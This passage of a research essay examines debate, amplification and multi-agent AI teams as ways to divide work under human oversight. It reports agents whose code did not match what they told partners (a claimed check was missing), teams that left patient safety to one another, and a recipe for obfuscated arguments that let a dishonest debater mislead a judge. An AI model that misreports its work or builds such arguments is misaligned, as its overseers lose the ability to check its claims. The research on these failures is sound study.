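Arguments of one to five steps gave Ought's misleading experts little room to hide a flaw. Hidden flaws became a much clearer problem in experiments on debate, where the arguments were longer. In debate, first proposed in 2018, two AI systems defend different answers to a question. They break their arguments into smaller claims and pursue one disputed claim at a time, so the human judge only has to settle a small point at the end.

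In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano report on debates in which people took the place of the AI systems and argued about physics problems. The judges had passed a test of critical reasoning but knew less physics than the debaters. At first, dishonest debaters could win by being evasive or by changing what they meant partway through. Barnes and Christiano found ways to stop this. For example, a debater could expose a change of meaning by questioning an opponent's teammate who had seen only the early part of the debate.

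But they found no remedy for what they call obfuscated arguments. In these, both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, but neither knows which step is at fault. A simplified version from formal logic shows how to build one. Suppose a debater wants to defend a false claim, F. The debater chooses another claim, A, which is about as likely to be true as false, and says:

1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

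Because F is false, exactly one of these statements is false. It is the first if A is false and the second if A is true. An opponent who doesn't know whether A is true can't tell which one to attack. The debater then defends each statement the same way, using a new uncertain claim each time. After ten rounds, there are 1,024 statements, exactly one of which is false. A judge who checks 100 of them at random has about a 10 percent chance of finding it.

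The honest debater could say that the argument must contain a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest debater can say the same about a correct argument if it is long and every step matters. In one physics debate, the honest debater had written about 30 statements and was less than halfway through the argument. If a judge is 99 percent sure of each of 30 statements, and any errors are independent, the judge should be only 74 percent sure that all of them are true. Barnes and Christiano say judges often needed at least 99 percent confidence in each statement to favor the honest side, which was probably unreasonable to expect.

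An obfuscated argument resembles an integration error because each piece seems acceptable by itself but the whole is wrong. When one function works in pixels and another in millimeters, the error lies only in their combination. But an obfuscated argument contains at least one faulty step, and somebody with enough knowledge or computing power could find the fault by examining that step alone.

Programmers usually don't realize they have an integration error until they combine the parts, whereas the honest debater in the physics debates knew from the start that the opponent's conclusion was false but couldn't prove it to the judge. Someone who can see the whole program can often trace an integration error by noticing that two parts rely on different assumptions, but seeing the whole argument isn't enough to find which of 1,024 plausible statements is false.

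Barnes and Christiano also dealt with a problem much closer to an integration error, in which a debater's claims were all true but together misleading. They added a question at each stage about which answer the claims supported, so that the honest debater could challenge the link from the claims to the conclusion. This let people discuss the kind of gap that Ought's judges had missed in the argument about the banned film.

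Iterated amplification has a corresponding weakness: someone may divide a question into subquestions that the AI model cannot answer reliably. Barnes and Christiano think people may have to go through the whole tree of subquestions to tell whether it is a bad tree that gives a wrong answer or a good one that gives a right answer. They call this a possibly important limitation of both amplification and debate.

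The limited human evidence comes mainly from physics problems, and the researchers had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. Obfuscation less clearly gave dishonest debaters an advantage in debates without a fixed structure, since they had many other tricks. The construction in formal logic does not depend on these experiments, but it shows only that such arguments are possible, not how often a trained AI system would produce them.

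### Estimating where the flaw might be

One solution would be to make debaters write out the entire argument, so the opponent could look for a mistake anywhere in it. *Doubly-efficient debate*, a method from 2024, did roughly this. But an AI system may reach an answer through a short chain of reasoning that people can't follow. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that a version of that reasoning people could follow might be far too long for the system to write.

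Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, kept the shorter kind of debate but changed what the opponent has to do. One AI system, the prover, defends an answer. The other, the estimator, doesn't have to find the mistake and only has to give sensible probabilities:

1. The prover divides the argument into a few subclaims.
2. The estimator says how likely each subclaim is to be true, taking account of how they depend on one another.
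3. The prover chooses a subclaim and says whether its probability is too high, too low or about right. It then divides that subclaim in the same way.
4. At the lowest level, a person judges one small point, which the protocol compares with the estimator's probability.

The prover gains points for correctly identifying the direction of the estimator's errors, and the estimator loses the same number. Suppose a false argument has five subclaims, exactly one of which is wrong, but neither system can identify which. The estimator can assign each subclaim a 20 percent chance of being the false one, which is consistent with its estimate that the conclusion is wrong. The prover can't reliably gain points because it can't tell which of these probabilities are too high or too low. Under the older rules, the opponent would have had to choose the false subclaim and would usually have failed.

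Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an estimator can limit a dishonest prover's average score in this way without needing far more computing power than the prover. An honest prover can still win if it can correctly answer every subquestion in the argument and the argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about the subclaims add up to only a small doubt about the conclusion. More precisely, if each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a probability ρε of being wrong, so a lower ρ means a more stable argument.

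Suppose 200 of 300 studies find that a drug works. The majority would disappear if 50 of those 200, or a quarter, were wrong, so ρ = 4. If a single error is enough to ruin a 300-step argument, or to make the output of a 300-function program wrong, then ρ = 300.

An honest prover may therefore lose with a correct argument that is too fragile. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because their method cannot distinguish true fragile arguments from false ones, and they consider it safer to reject both. In their software example, an AI system must supply enough tests to make a good case for its code even if the reviewer doubts any one of them. A July 2026 version corrected an error in the original paper's definition of stability.

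The method may also take a lot of work. The proven upper bound on the estimator's work includes a factor of $2^{3q}$, where q is the number of subclaims at each step. For five subclaims, this factor is 32,768. A five-level argument with five subclaims at each step has only 3,125 claims at the bottom, so checking them all could take less work. The estimator may do far less work than the bound allows, but it is proven to save work only on much larger arguments that are also very stable.

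*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes a simpler protocol in which honesty is the best strategy whatever the other side does. This guarantee is stronger than that of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, which assumes that the prover commits to a strategy first and the estimator then responds. Both protocols cover the same class of stable problems, so the newer one offers no new guarantee for arguments that a single wrong step can overturn.

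## Experiments and case reports with AI agents

Ought stopped running question trees with people partly because human work was too slow and expensive. Language models remove that obstacle, since a model can answer a subquestion in seconds and thousands of copies can run at once. Researchers have therefore rebuilt many of the earlier arrangements with models as workers. In some studies, each model handles one small piece of text. More recent studies use agents, which are models that can edit files, run programs and decide what to do next.

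How to interpret the results depends on how capable the agents are. If each agent could have done the whole job alone, an experiment measures the loss from dividing the work. Amplification depends on dividing jobs that no single copy could do.

### Crowd workflows with a model in every role

Grunde-McLaughlin, Lam and colleagues (2023), in *Designing LLM Chains by Adapting Techniques from Crowdsourcing Workflows*, made the most direct comparison between crowds and models. They surveyed 107 papers, then rebuilt three crowd systems with GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weak model by today's standards. The systems were Soylent's sequence of finding, fixing and verifying, which they used to shorten text; Cascade, which sorts a list of items into a tree of categories; and Mechanical Novel, in which workers repeatedly suggest changes to a short story and then make them. For comparison, they also had the model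 do each whole task with a single prompt.

Dividing the work helped the model keep track of items. When it categorized a whole list at once, it left out at least one item in 84 percent of its attempts, while the workflow, which handled items one at a time, never lost any. The 200 crowd workers who compared the stories preferred the workflow's to the single-request ones by 124 to 76 for imagery and by 137 to 63 for originality. The overall vote was closer, at 112 to 88, a margin that could be due to chance.

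But the researchers could not simply replace people with GPT-3.5. Soylent's workers could choose whether to edit, merge or delete a phrase, while the model did better with a separate request for each kind of edit. It also altered quotations and proposed shortening phrases that were not in the text. The researchers had to add ordinary software to check for these mistakes.

The copies' answers were also too similar. Several people who read the same story will usually suggest different improvements, but GPT-3.5 kept giving generic advice, such as adding more detail. Giving it a list of earlier suggestions to avoid seemed to make it repeat them more often. The researchers then had the model screen its suggestions for repetition and other faults, which removed nearly half of them. GPT-3.5 was a less reliable checker than a crowd worker, especially at noticing changes in meaning. Agreement among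 its copies was therefore weaker evidence of a good answer than agreement among people.

The output also lost some coherence. The shortened texts had abrupt transitions because the model edited their parts separately. Three of the stories revealed the same information more than once, and another jumped to a new time and place because the workflow never revised one of its scenes. The model often worked from a summary of the story, since the full text and instructions would not fit into one request. Crowd workers preferred the plots of the single-request stories by 107 votes to 93, though this difference is also small enough to be due to chance.

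The workflows averaged 2,398 model calls per story and 18,898 per category tree, compared with one call for the undivided version. Human designers had worked out how to divide the tasks years earlier, and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues adjusted that division by trial and error. The experiment shows that a weak model can, with help, carry out the steps of someone else's plan, but it did not test whether the model could have made the plan.

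### A million moves by small models

The most impressive result for weak workers comes from Meyerson and colleagues, who used one-step voting to solve a million-step Towers of Hanoi puzzle. The puzzle has three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes $2^D - 1$ moves, so 20 disks need 1,048,575. In tests from 2025, leading models that wrote out the whole solution usually succeeded with up to five or six disks and almost always failed with more.

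Meyerson and colleagues gave each agent a single move to make:

1. An agent receives the current position, the previous move and the strategy.
2. It replies with the next move and the position that results.
3. Other copies answer the same question until one answer is far enough ahead in the vote.
4. The winning move and position go to the next agent, which sees none of the moves before that one.

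The researchers also discarded incorrectly formatted replies before the vote instead of repairing them, because a model that breaks the format has often made a reasoning mistake too, and other copies of the model may make the same kind of mistake. With these precautions, relatively small models without special training in long reasoning were enough.

The puzzle suits this approach unusually well. One well-known strategy alternates between moving the smallest disk to the next peg in a fixed direction and making the only legal move with another disk. An agent given the position and the previous move can tell which kind of move comes next, so it needs no other context. Two correct moves cannot rest on different assumptions, so dividing the moves among agents cannot make the solution inconsistent.

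Voting also requires answers that software can compare. This is simple when agents name a disk and a peg, but harder with code, because programmers can write the same function in very different ways. The right answer must also be more common than any particular wrong one, which is easy to arrange when each step follows a rule.

Meyerson and colleagues took the puzzle's division into steps as given and called finding good divisions automatically an open question. Each of their workers could usually make any single move correctly, but could not make a million in a row without a mistake. The result shows that division and voting can overcome this unreliability, but it provides little evidence about workers who lack the skill for some of the steps.

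*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) analyzes networks in which agents check each other's claims. Its theory predicts that breaking up a long task and checking each piece can bring errors close to zero. The theory does not cover open debate between models, because their messages can be persuasive and confidently wrong.

### Which tasks gain from a team

Results are mixed on tasks without such a convenient structure. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks. In one kind of team, the agents worked separately and software joined their answers. In the others, they reported to a central coordinator, talked to each other, or did both. The nine models tested, three each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, ranged from GPT-5 nano and Gemini 2.0 Flash to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude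 Sonnet 4.5. Teams and single agents had the same total computing budget.

On financial analysis, single agents averaged 34.9 percent and centrally coordinated teams averaged 63.1 percent, a relative gain of 81 percent. A team could search several sources at once, while a single agent had to search news and company filings one after another.

On planning tasks from the game Minecraft, every kind of team did worse than a single agent. Single agents averaged 56.8 percent, the best kind of team 34.6 percent and agents working separately 17 percent. In one task, a single agent looked up the recipe for a stone wall, put the material in place and made the wall. A team gave the recipe to one agent and had another check the supplies, which everyone could already see, so only the third agent did anything necessary. Because the budget was fixed, the team also had fewer turns left for the actual work.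 Teams with a larger budget might have come closer to the single agent's score.

Results on software fell in between. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, teams did 2 to 15 percent worse than single agents. Kim and colleagues used only 20 problems for each combination of model and team, so the smaller differences mean little.

A central coordinator did not consistently improve the results. It worked best for finance, but agents that talked to each other without one did better at Minecraft planning and web research. *Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) also found that the best amount of central control depends on the task, and that partial control was often the most accurate.

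Kim and colleagues report that errors grew 17.2-fold when agents worked separately and 4.4-fold with a central coordinator. These figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures caused, based on records of what the agents wrote. Measured by failed tasks, teams made only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many errors as single agents, so the case for coordinators is weaker than the larger figures suggest.

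In the study, teams also tended to stop helping once a single agent could solve more than about 45 percent of the tasks. This could be because single agents were already doing well or because the tasks were hard to divide. Financial analysis was both hard for single agents and easy to divide, while the Minecraft tasks were easier for them and had to be done in order. Six sets of tasks are too few to tell the two explanations apart. The first would be encouraging for amplification, which needs division to help weak workers most.

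In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Cemri and colleagues examined how teams of agents fail instead of how often. They identified 14 types of failure and sorted them into three groups: poor system design, agents working at cross-purposes, and inadequate checks on the result. Later experiments, in which agents write parts of the same program, have looked closely at the second group.

### Two agents, one program

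*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of agents on 652 tasks from 12 open-source libraries. The two agents had to add different features to the same software. Each worked on its own copy of the code, saw only its own request and could message its partner at any time. The researchers then merged the two sets of changes and ran the tests for both features. They had written a joint solution for every group of features, so they knew the requests were compatible.

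Pairs of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded on only about 25 percent of the tasks, roughly half the rate of one agent that received both requests. Since these models were strong for their time and could do more of the work alone, most of the loss came from dividing it.

Messages took up as much as a fifth of the agents' actions and reduced merge conflicts, which occur when two sets of changes affect the same lines and software can't combine them. Conflicts occurred in 29 percent of the runs in which an agent's first message included a plan, and in 52 percent of the others. But messages did not significantly raise the success rate. In one case, two agents carefully agreed on which lines each would edit but never discussed what values their code should use.

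Khatua and colleagues read the records of 50 failures to find their causes. In 42 percent, one agent had clearly explained what it was doing, and the other ignored the explanation. In 32 percent, an agent's code did not match what it had told its partner. One agent, for example, said it had added a check to a function, but the check was missing from the merged code. Its partner could not verify the claim because it could not see the other agent's copy of the code. Poor communication explained the remaining 26 percent. Workers in CrowdCode often failed to ask about a shared assumption because they didn't know they were making one, whereas the AI agents sometimes had the information and did not use it.

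The success rate on 46 tasks fell from 68.6 percent with two agents to 46.5 percent with three and 30 percent with four. If each agent succeeded or failed independently, the two-agent rate would imply 57 percent for three agents and 47 percent for four. If success instead required every pair of agents to be compatible, and pairs were independent, it would imply 32 and 10 percent. The actual rates lie between these predictions, so the difficulty grew faster than the number of agents but more slowly than Brooks's count of pairs.

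A newer study shows that better models have not removed the problem. Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, tested Claude Opus 4.8 and three open-weight models, which anyone can download: Qwen3.8 Flash Next, DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM 5.3 Flash. Some tasks had clashing requests, which required different changes to the same code but still had a joint solution. Others had connecting requests, where one agent's code had to work with the other's. The table gives the percentage of tasks in which the final program met both requests:

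| Arrangement | Opus 4.8, clashing | Opus 4.8, connecting | Open-weight average, clashing | Open-weight average, connecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent does both | 62 | 86 | 60 | 72 |
| One agent sees both and delegates each to a subagent | 58 | 77 | 46 | 59 |
| Two agents take one turn each | 54 | 77 | 60 | 71 |
| Two agents work at once, unaware of each other | 16 | 57 | 19 | 53 |
| Two agents work at once and can send messages | 20 | 63 | 24 | 66 |
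| The same, but each also sees the other's request | 56 | 83 | 48 | 71 |

The open-weight models did more tasks than Opus, so the percentages for different models are not directly comparable.

Most of the loss came from missing context. Two Opus agents that could send each other messages succeeded on 20 percent of the clashing tasks. When each could also read its partner's request, they succeeded on 56 percent, nearly as many as one agent working alone. An agent could have copied its request into a message, but being able to send messages was evidently not enough to make agents share what mattered and act on it.

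A coordinator that had read both requests also avoided most of the loss, even though it delegated all the programming. With this setup, Opus lost only four points on clashing tasks, which could be due to chance, while the weaker models lost 14. They may have been worse at delegating, but the subagents were weaker too, so the experiment does not show which mattered more. A coordinator's job is easier with only two requests to read. Mediratta and colleagues point out that nobody could read every request in a project with thousands of developers.

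Taking turns worked well, because the second agent could see what the first had done. Surprisingly, showing it the history of the first agent's edits raised the share of handoffs in which agents overwrote earlier work from 15 to 30 percent. The records suggest that an agent without the history treated the existing code as something to build on, while an agent with it compared the other's edits with its own request and took them for failed attempts to fulfill it.

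### How many integration errors stay hidden

When Opus agents working in parallel failed on clashing tasks, 58 percent of the failures involved two changes that each passed their own tests but could not be combined successfully. Almost all of these caused a merge conflict, which ordinary version-control software would have revealed immediately. In 53 percent of the failures on connecting tasks, the two halves merged without a conflict but were mismatched in something like a name or data format, and the error appeared only when someone tested the combined program.

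*Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) gives an example with a shop's prices. One agent speeds up the program by keeping a copy of each price in memory, and makes the existing update function discard the copy whenever a price changes. Another agent, which has no information about the copies, adds a function that updates many prices in the database at once. Each change works by itself, and the two merge cleanly. But when the new function lowers a price from 100 to 80, customers still see 100 because the old copy is still in memory.

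To measure how often merging separately written changes causes errors, Xia and colleagues took 417 pairs of past changes to Django, a widely used tool for building websites, and had AI agents redo the changes in each pair separately. When they ran the same tests on the individual changes and the merged programs, just one of 834 runs had an error that appeared only after merging. They had at first seemed to find many such errors because they had run more tests on the merged programs, which exposed some errors that were already there before the merge.

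Hidden integration errors may be less rare than this result suggests, because Xia and colleagues left out pairs whose original changes caused merge conflicts. Human developers had also reviewed all the original changes, which may have removed any incompatibility before the agents saw the requests. When Xia and colleagues deliberately changed a Django function while an agent was writing code that used it, GPT-5.5 produced an error in 105 of 108 runs. A short, accurate message about the change prevented the failure in 89 of the 108.

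The 97 percent failure rate and the single error in 834 runs measure different things. Agents nearly always fail when an assumption they rely on changes without their knowledge, but most pairs of tasks in a well-organized project may never create that situation. The benchmarks where agents did so badly contain only tasks that the researchers chose or wrote to interfere with each other. None of these studies measured how often unreviewed agents interfere with each other in everyday work.

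### Eight programmers and nobody in charge of safety

In some of Mediratta and colleagues' runs, the agents agreed on a good joint design, but each left the merging to the other. The NTT employee who assumed that somebody else would complete the microtasks made a similar mistake. Psychologists have studied this diffusion of responsibility since the 1960s, when experiments showed that people are less likely to help in an emergency if others are present.

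*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single AI agents with teams of nine. Each agent or team wrote a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In each team, a manager divided the program into eight parts and gave one to each of eight programmers. All the agents in a team used the same Claude model.

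The program could not meet both of its goals, which were to catch at least 95 percent of sepsis cases and to keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and sending one home cost $500. Of the 100 patients in the final test, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95 percent meant treating at least 27 people, for an average cost of $1,445 per patient. Staying within the budget meant treating no more than 14. The agents therefore had to decide how many missed cases to accept in return for lower costs.

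Teams accepted many more. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases that teams' programs caught was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by single agents' programs. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7, 35 with Opus 4.6, five with Opus 4.1 and one with Sonnet 4.6. In a second experiment, the agents had to recommend news articles that would attract readers without spreading misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. More capable models therefore did not always make safer teams, and a good result on one task did not predict the result on the other.

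Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the agents' records. In the sepsis experiment, teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data, less likely to notice that it was missing patients, and less likely to act when they did notice. Programmers tended to stay within their own parts of the program. Users often want this from an agent, but here it left no agent to deal with a problem with the whole program.

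Across all five models, single agents scored about 24 points higher than teams. Among runs with the same record of testing, noticing and trying to fix the problem, the gap shrank to about four points. This suggests diffusion of responsibility explains most of the gap, but the model that read the records had access to each run's outcome, which could have influenced its findings. On the news task, the explanation fit the results consistently only for Opus 4.7.

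The attempts to repair the teams are better evidence, because the researchers changed one thing at a time and ran each arrangement about 30 times per model:

| Change to the sepsis team | Result |
|---|---|
| Agents review each other's work | Did not reliably help |
| Reviewers also look for safety problems | Did not reliably help |
| Every programmer is responsible for safety | Did not reliably help |
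| Programmers report safety concerns to the manager | Did not reliably help |
| All agents share a group chat | Partly helped with the two most capable models |
| The manager writes a safety document before dividing the work | Raised scores by about 15 points on average |
| One programmer becomes the safety lead and may change any file | Raised scores by about 26 points on average |
| Safety document and safety lead together | Raised scores by about 32 points on average |

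The original teams already had a coordinator who saw the whole task and divided it, but they had no agent assigned to check the combined program and authorized to repair it. Making all eight programmers responsible did not solve this problem. Flash teams had named one "directly responsible individual" for each task for much the same reason, but a safety lead is responsible for the safety of the combined program, which is not part of any single task.

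The safety document seems to have worked differently. Srinivasan and colleagues think it made each programmer more cautious, and teams that had it did not test their programs more often or notice more problems. The lead and document together were also the most reliable remedy in the news experiment, where they brought teams close to the single agents with every model except Opus 4.6.

A third experiment had teams of 11 or 12 agents write consulting proposals, some of them for unethical projects such as evading sanctions. Opus 4.1 teams wrote less ethical proposals than a single agent did, but adding an independent ethics lead made the teams' proposals more ethical than the single agent's. However, a Claude model graded these proposals, and all three experiments used only Claude models.

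The sepsis programs that missed more patients also saved more money, and a client who cared only about costs might have preferred them, so a low safety score does not mean that a team wrote bad code. Srinivasan and colleagues are worried because the same model made a different choice when it worked in a team, which means that tests of a single agent do not show how a team will behave. Similarly, every worker in a question tree could mean well while nobody checks the combined result of their answers.

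### A compiler and a port

Two large projects from 2026 show what strong agents can do when they have good tests. In the first, *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini had 16 Claude Opus 4.6 agents work on a C compiler. They wrote 100,000 lines of code in nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of about $20,000. The compiler could build a working version of Linux for three types of processor.

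The agents chose their own tasks, with no lead agent dividing the work. Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, built the shared workspace and the tests that showed what was still broken. This worked well while hundreds of separate tests were failing, because each agent could take a different one. Linux was harder because building it was effectively one enormous test. Every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, so 16 agents achieved little more than one.

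Carlini solved this with GCC, an established C compiler. He had GCC compile most of the Linux files, chosen at random, and the new compiler compile the rest. If Linux then failed to run, the fault had to be in the files the new compiler had compiled. Each agent could work on different files, so the agents could again look for different bugs. The better test oracle let them divide the problem, though they were no more capable than before. Finding that solution took a skilled person who understood the whole project.

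The workers' ability also mattered. Earlier Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 could write one that passed large test suites but could not compile large real programs, and Opus 4.6 could write one that did both. Good tests did not make up for a model that lacked the ability, but this comparison does not show whether a single Opus 4.6 agent with the same budget would have done as well as 16.

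Chris Lattner, who created several widely used compiler tools, reviewed the code. According to Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, Lattner was generally impressed and thought it resembled a competent textbook compiler that a strong team of undergraduates might write. This is some evidence that agents without a lead can produce a coherent design. But compilers are among the most thoroughly documented kinds of software, and the model had probably seen their standard structure many times. The crowds that wrote encyclopedia articles for CrowdForge also had a familiar format to follow. Carlini also could not get the agents to fix some of the compiler's limitations.

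The second project translated Bun, a set of tools for running and building JavaScript software, from about 535,000 lines of the programming language Zig into another language, Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner did this, mostly with a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. The port took 11 days, with one engineer supervising the agents. Sumner created Bun and had worked on it since 2021. He now works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025, so he has an interest in Claude's success.

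A summary of *Rewriting Bun in Rust* on another programmer's website describes the port as mechanical and driven by Bun's test suite. Willison (2026) admired the engineering around the agents, which included trial runs and "adversarial review", where agents look for faults in each other's work. Sumner was therefore heavily involved in the port. He already had what Naur called the theory of the program, and could use it to decide how the agents should work and what to check.

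| | Million-step puzzle | C compiler | Bun port |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who divided the work | Researchers, in advance | Agents chose tasks, with tests and a workspace that Carlini built | Sumner, who designed and supervised the workflow |
| Test oracle | Known rules and solution, with voting at each step | Compiler tests and GCC | Bun's existing tests |
| Workers | Small models | Claude Opus 4.6 | Pre-release Claude Fable 5 |
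| Could one worker have done it alone? | No | Unknown | Unknown |

Only the puzzle clearly shows that a team can do something its members could not do alone. The compiler and the port show that strong agents can share a large codebase and finish something useful, which Brooks might not have expected from 16 programmers without an architect. However, most of the hard decisions in both projects had been made before the agents started. The C language has a published standard, and compiling a C program with GCC can settle what it should do. Bun's old code showed how the parts fitted together, and its tests could reveal many of the differences in the new version. NTT's engineers had no earlier version to copy when they designed the accounting application, and a planner asking which transit system a city should build has no reference answer to compare with.

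## Does the evidence from crowds carry over to amplification?

Someone who used amplification to choose a transit system would have no old codebase or reference compiler to check against. Crowd projects often lacked such checks too, so their failures may be a warning. The argument from crowds to amplification has three premises and a conclusion:

1. When organizers divided complex work among people who knew little about the rest of it, the results were poor unless a skilled coordinator planned and assembled the work.
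2. Amplification divides complex work in the same way.
3. None of the differences between crowds and amplification removes the causes of the trouble.
4. Amplification will therefore also give poor results, or will need a coordinator about as capable as the system it should produce.

The first premise is true as a tendency, but the studies give clearer evidence that successful projects had coordinators than that projects need them. NTT and TPI never let a crowd plan anything, and Turkomatic's requesters may have improved its results only because they knew what they wanted. The conclusion also goes a little too far, because although NTT's engineer could have written the whole program himself, the medical student who started the ambulance project could not have written the app. Most of the dispute concerns the third premise.

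### Why critics expect amplification to fail

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, thinks anyone who has worked in a company could have predicted the trouble. He calls HCH, the unlimited question tree, an infinite bureaucracy. He thinks large organizations do badly mainly because good interfaces, or clean ways to split a problem, are hard to find when nobody has split the problem before. He accepts that production lines and competitive markets divide work well. But amplification has to divide almost any problem, then divide the pieces, and one piece that people can't split may spoil the answer.

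Wentworth sees the difficulty even between two people. A business owner knows what a contract should achieve, and a lawyer knows contract law. Wentworth expects the pair to write a worse contract than a business owner who is also a legal expert, much as a person may get less from a knowledgeable AI model than an expert would. He says he has seen this in a technology company, where a product designer who could program did far better than one who had to rely on an engineer. For centuries, businesses have had strong financial reasons to solve this problem, but he thinks they still have no general solution. These are one person's impressions, which he presented as a deliberately one-sided rant.

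Another critic described engineering teams of about ten people who constantly explain things to each other until their knowledge largely overlaps. They need this overlap because the best way to fix a laser problem may be to change an algorithm. A hundred people with a tenth of the time each would never build up that shared knowledge.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, another AI safety researcher, asked in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018) how a tree could understand something that none of its workers understands. He imagined workers who exist for one day, start out knowing arithmetic and can learn algebra by evening. He doubted that any number of them could invent Hessian-free optimization, a method for training neural networks that requires calculus and has no simple metaphor to explain it. They might manage it by carrying out the steps of a more intelligent program,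 but they wouldn't understand what they were doing.

This would also undermine the safety of the method. The philosopher John Searle imagined someone who knows no Chinese but answers messages in Chinese by following written rules. As Yudkowsky pointed out, that person cannot express their own taste in restaurant orders. Well-meaning workers would likewise be unable to steer a plan whose purpose none of them could see. *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* lists among the method's key assumptions that amplification preserves good aims and that at least some experts can keep applying it until they reach any level of ability the task requires.

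Yudkowsky also rejected the comparison with programs that teach themselves Go, because the rules of Go determine who won. If a network plays better when it runs for longer, but only up to a point, a second network that learns to imitate the long run cannot get past that point. Without an outside score, neither network has a way to detect whether it is still improving. By the same reasoning, amplification can reach only the answers its workers would eventually reach together.

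### How Christiano and Ought replied

Christiano accepted this limit, but thought that even people who each had little time would eventually reach good enough answers. He also agreed that good parts do not guarantee a good whole. He claimed that systems acquire bad aims when something selects for them, and he hoped to begin with weak workers free of such selection pressures and combine them without adding any. He thought he and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about how far people can divide thinking, and he wanted to settle the question by experiment.

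In a later discussion, Christiano could not see why 100,000 scientists working in sequence for a week each, or about 1,900 years in total, would fail to match one scientist working for a year. The person he was debating found it plausible that scientists with a week each could do this, but not scientists with only minutes each. Ten million scientists with ten minutes each would have about 190 years in total, but none of them could learn in ten minutes what the others had discovered, so they might not match one scientist working for a week.

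Christiano replied that no single worker needs to hold a whole theory. One can represent constraint A, another can represent constraint B, and a third can refer to "the theory that satisfies both". Programmers do something similar when they call a function without reading its code. This works for knowledge that somebody has written down, but Naur's programmers had knowledge that they could use only by looking at a problem themselves. Christiano acknowledged that short, narrow questions may give no access to such knowledge, in which case the tree would have to relearn the skill from scratch.

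Ought argued instead that a question tree can carry out any procedure a computer can, so if a tree fails, the workers must have been unable to discover the right procedure by combining short tasks. They can also ask for help with finding it. One subquestion can be "What approach should we take?", and the next can ask for the result of applying that approach. This gives planning as much labor as it needs, but it doesn't fully answer Yudkowsky, because workers who carry out an approach they cannot understand are in the position he described.

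### More labor and more time

Amplification can tolerate more wasted labor than any company could afford. Before anyone had played Ought's relay, Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who is more hopeful about amplification, estimated that splitting one problem into ten-minute turns would make it more than 50 times slower, for a total of over 250 hours, or 1,500 turns. A business would give up at that point, but amplification needs the tree only to produce training examples, after which the model answers in one step. Christiano said the tree itself "is not intended to be competitive", though the finished model must be. He thought that even a tenfold slowdown in the finished model would almost certainly doom the approach.

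Because of this difference, the findings about efficiency don't matter for amplification. Crowd members in the shop experiment produced about a fifth less per person, and NTT's engineer needed 48 minutes to prepare each microtask, but Ought's view was that even the most expensive method is acceptable as long as it is correct.

Mistakes are harder to remove by adding labor. In CrowdCode, most people who misread a description never asked about it, and more workers would not have made them ask. Shah notes that a model that delegates two subquestions at a time would, after 100 rounds of training, approximate a tree of $2^{100}$ workers, or about $10^{30}$. He thinks an organization of that size could use methods no human organization has tried. Wentworth replies that the problems of a bureaucracy get worse as it grows, and that hoping for this trend to reverse at enormous sizes could excuse almost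 any proposal. Nobody has evidence about organizations of that size, so the difference in size weakens the argument from crowds but doesn't support amplification.

The crowd studies were also short. CrowdCode's crowd of six stopped after five hours with a program that needed only 13 lines changed or added, and 15 of Ought's 40 relays lasted less than an hour. An unfinished program does not show that the task was impossible, and amplification only requires that it be possible. But more time did not always help. The faulty line in one of Ought's relays was still there after 41 players, and TPI's list of open issues grew as more contests ended.

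### Copies, training and context

Real organizations also suffer from conflicting interests. Wei Dai, who is skeptical of HCH, points out that economists' theories of why organizations are inefficient generally assume that members want different things. Copies of one helpful worker would not compete for promotion or write needlessly long test lists to please reviewers, so the findings about bad incentives may not carry over.

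Shared aims do not solve every coordination problem, though. During the pandemic, the members of one shared house trusted each other completely but spent hours each week negotiating what everyone could do. They had argued because it was hard to know how much an activity was worth to one person and how much risk it posed to the others. They eventually put a price on risk, letting anyone go out if they paid the house a dollar for each "microcovid", a one-in-a-million chance of infection. The AI teams in the sepsis experiment are a closer comparison. All the agents in a team were copies of one model, and they still left safety to each other.

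Copies do have a practical advantage in following a shared procedure. A company has to train every new employee, whereas designers can develop a detailed procedure for one model and use it in every copy. Wentworth accepts this point and thinks defenders should test it with people. A shared procedure would save much of the time that crowd workers spent learning unfamiliar tasks, but it would not give one copy what another has just worked out. Shah remarked that even a copy of himself who knew the answer would find it hard to explain the solution to another copy. Copies also make the same mistakes, so agreement between them is less reassuring.

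Ought's relay players were inexperienced, and Ought thought they might get better at dividing problems with practice. An AI model could practice far more. In the original amplification procedure, the model H′ only learns to imitate how a person splits questions. But the person can ask for advice on splitting, and some researchers expect the model to take over that job early in training. The results from inexperienced players are therefore weak evidence of how well a trained model would divide questions.

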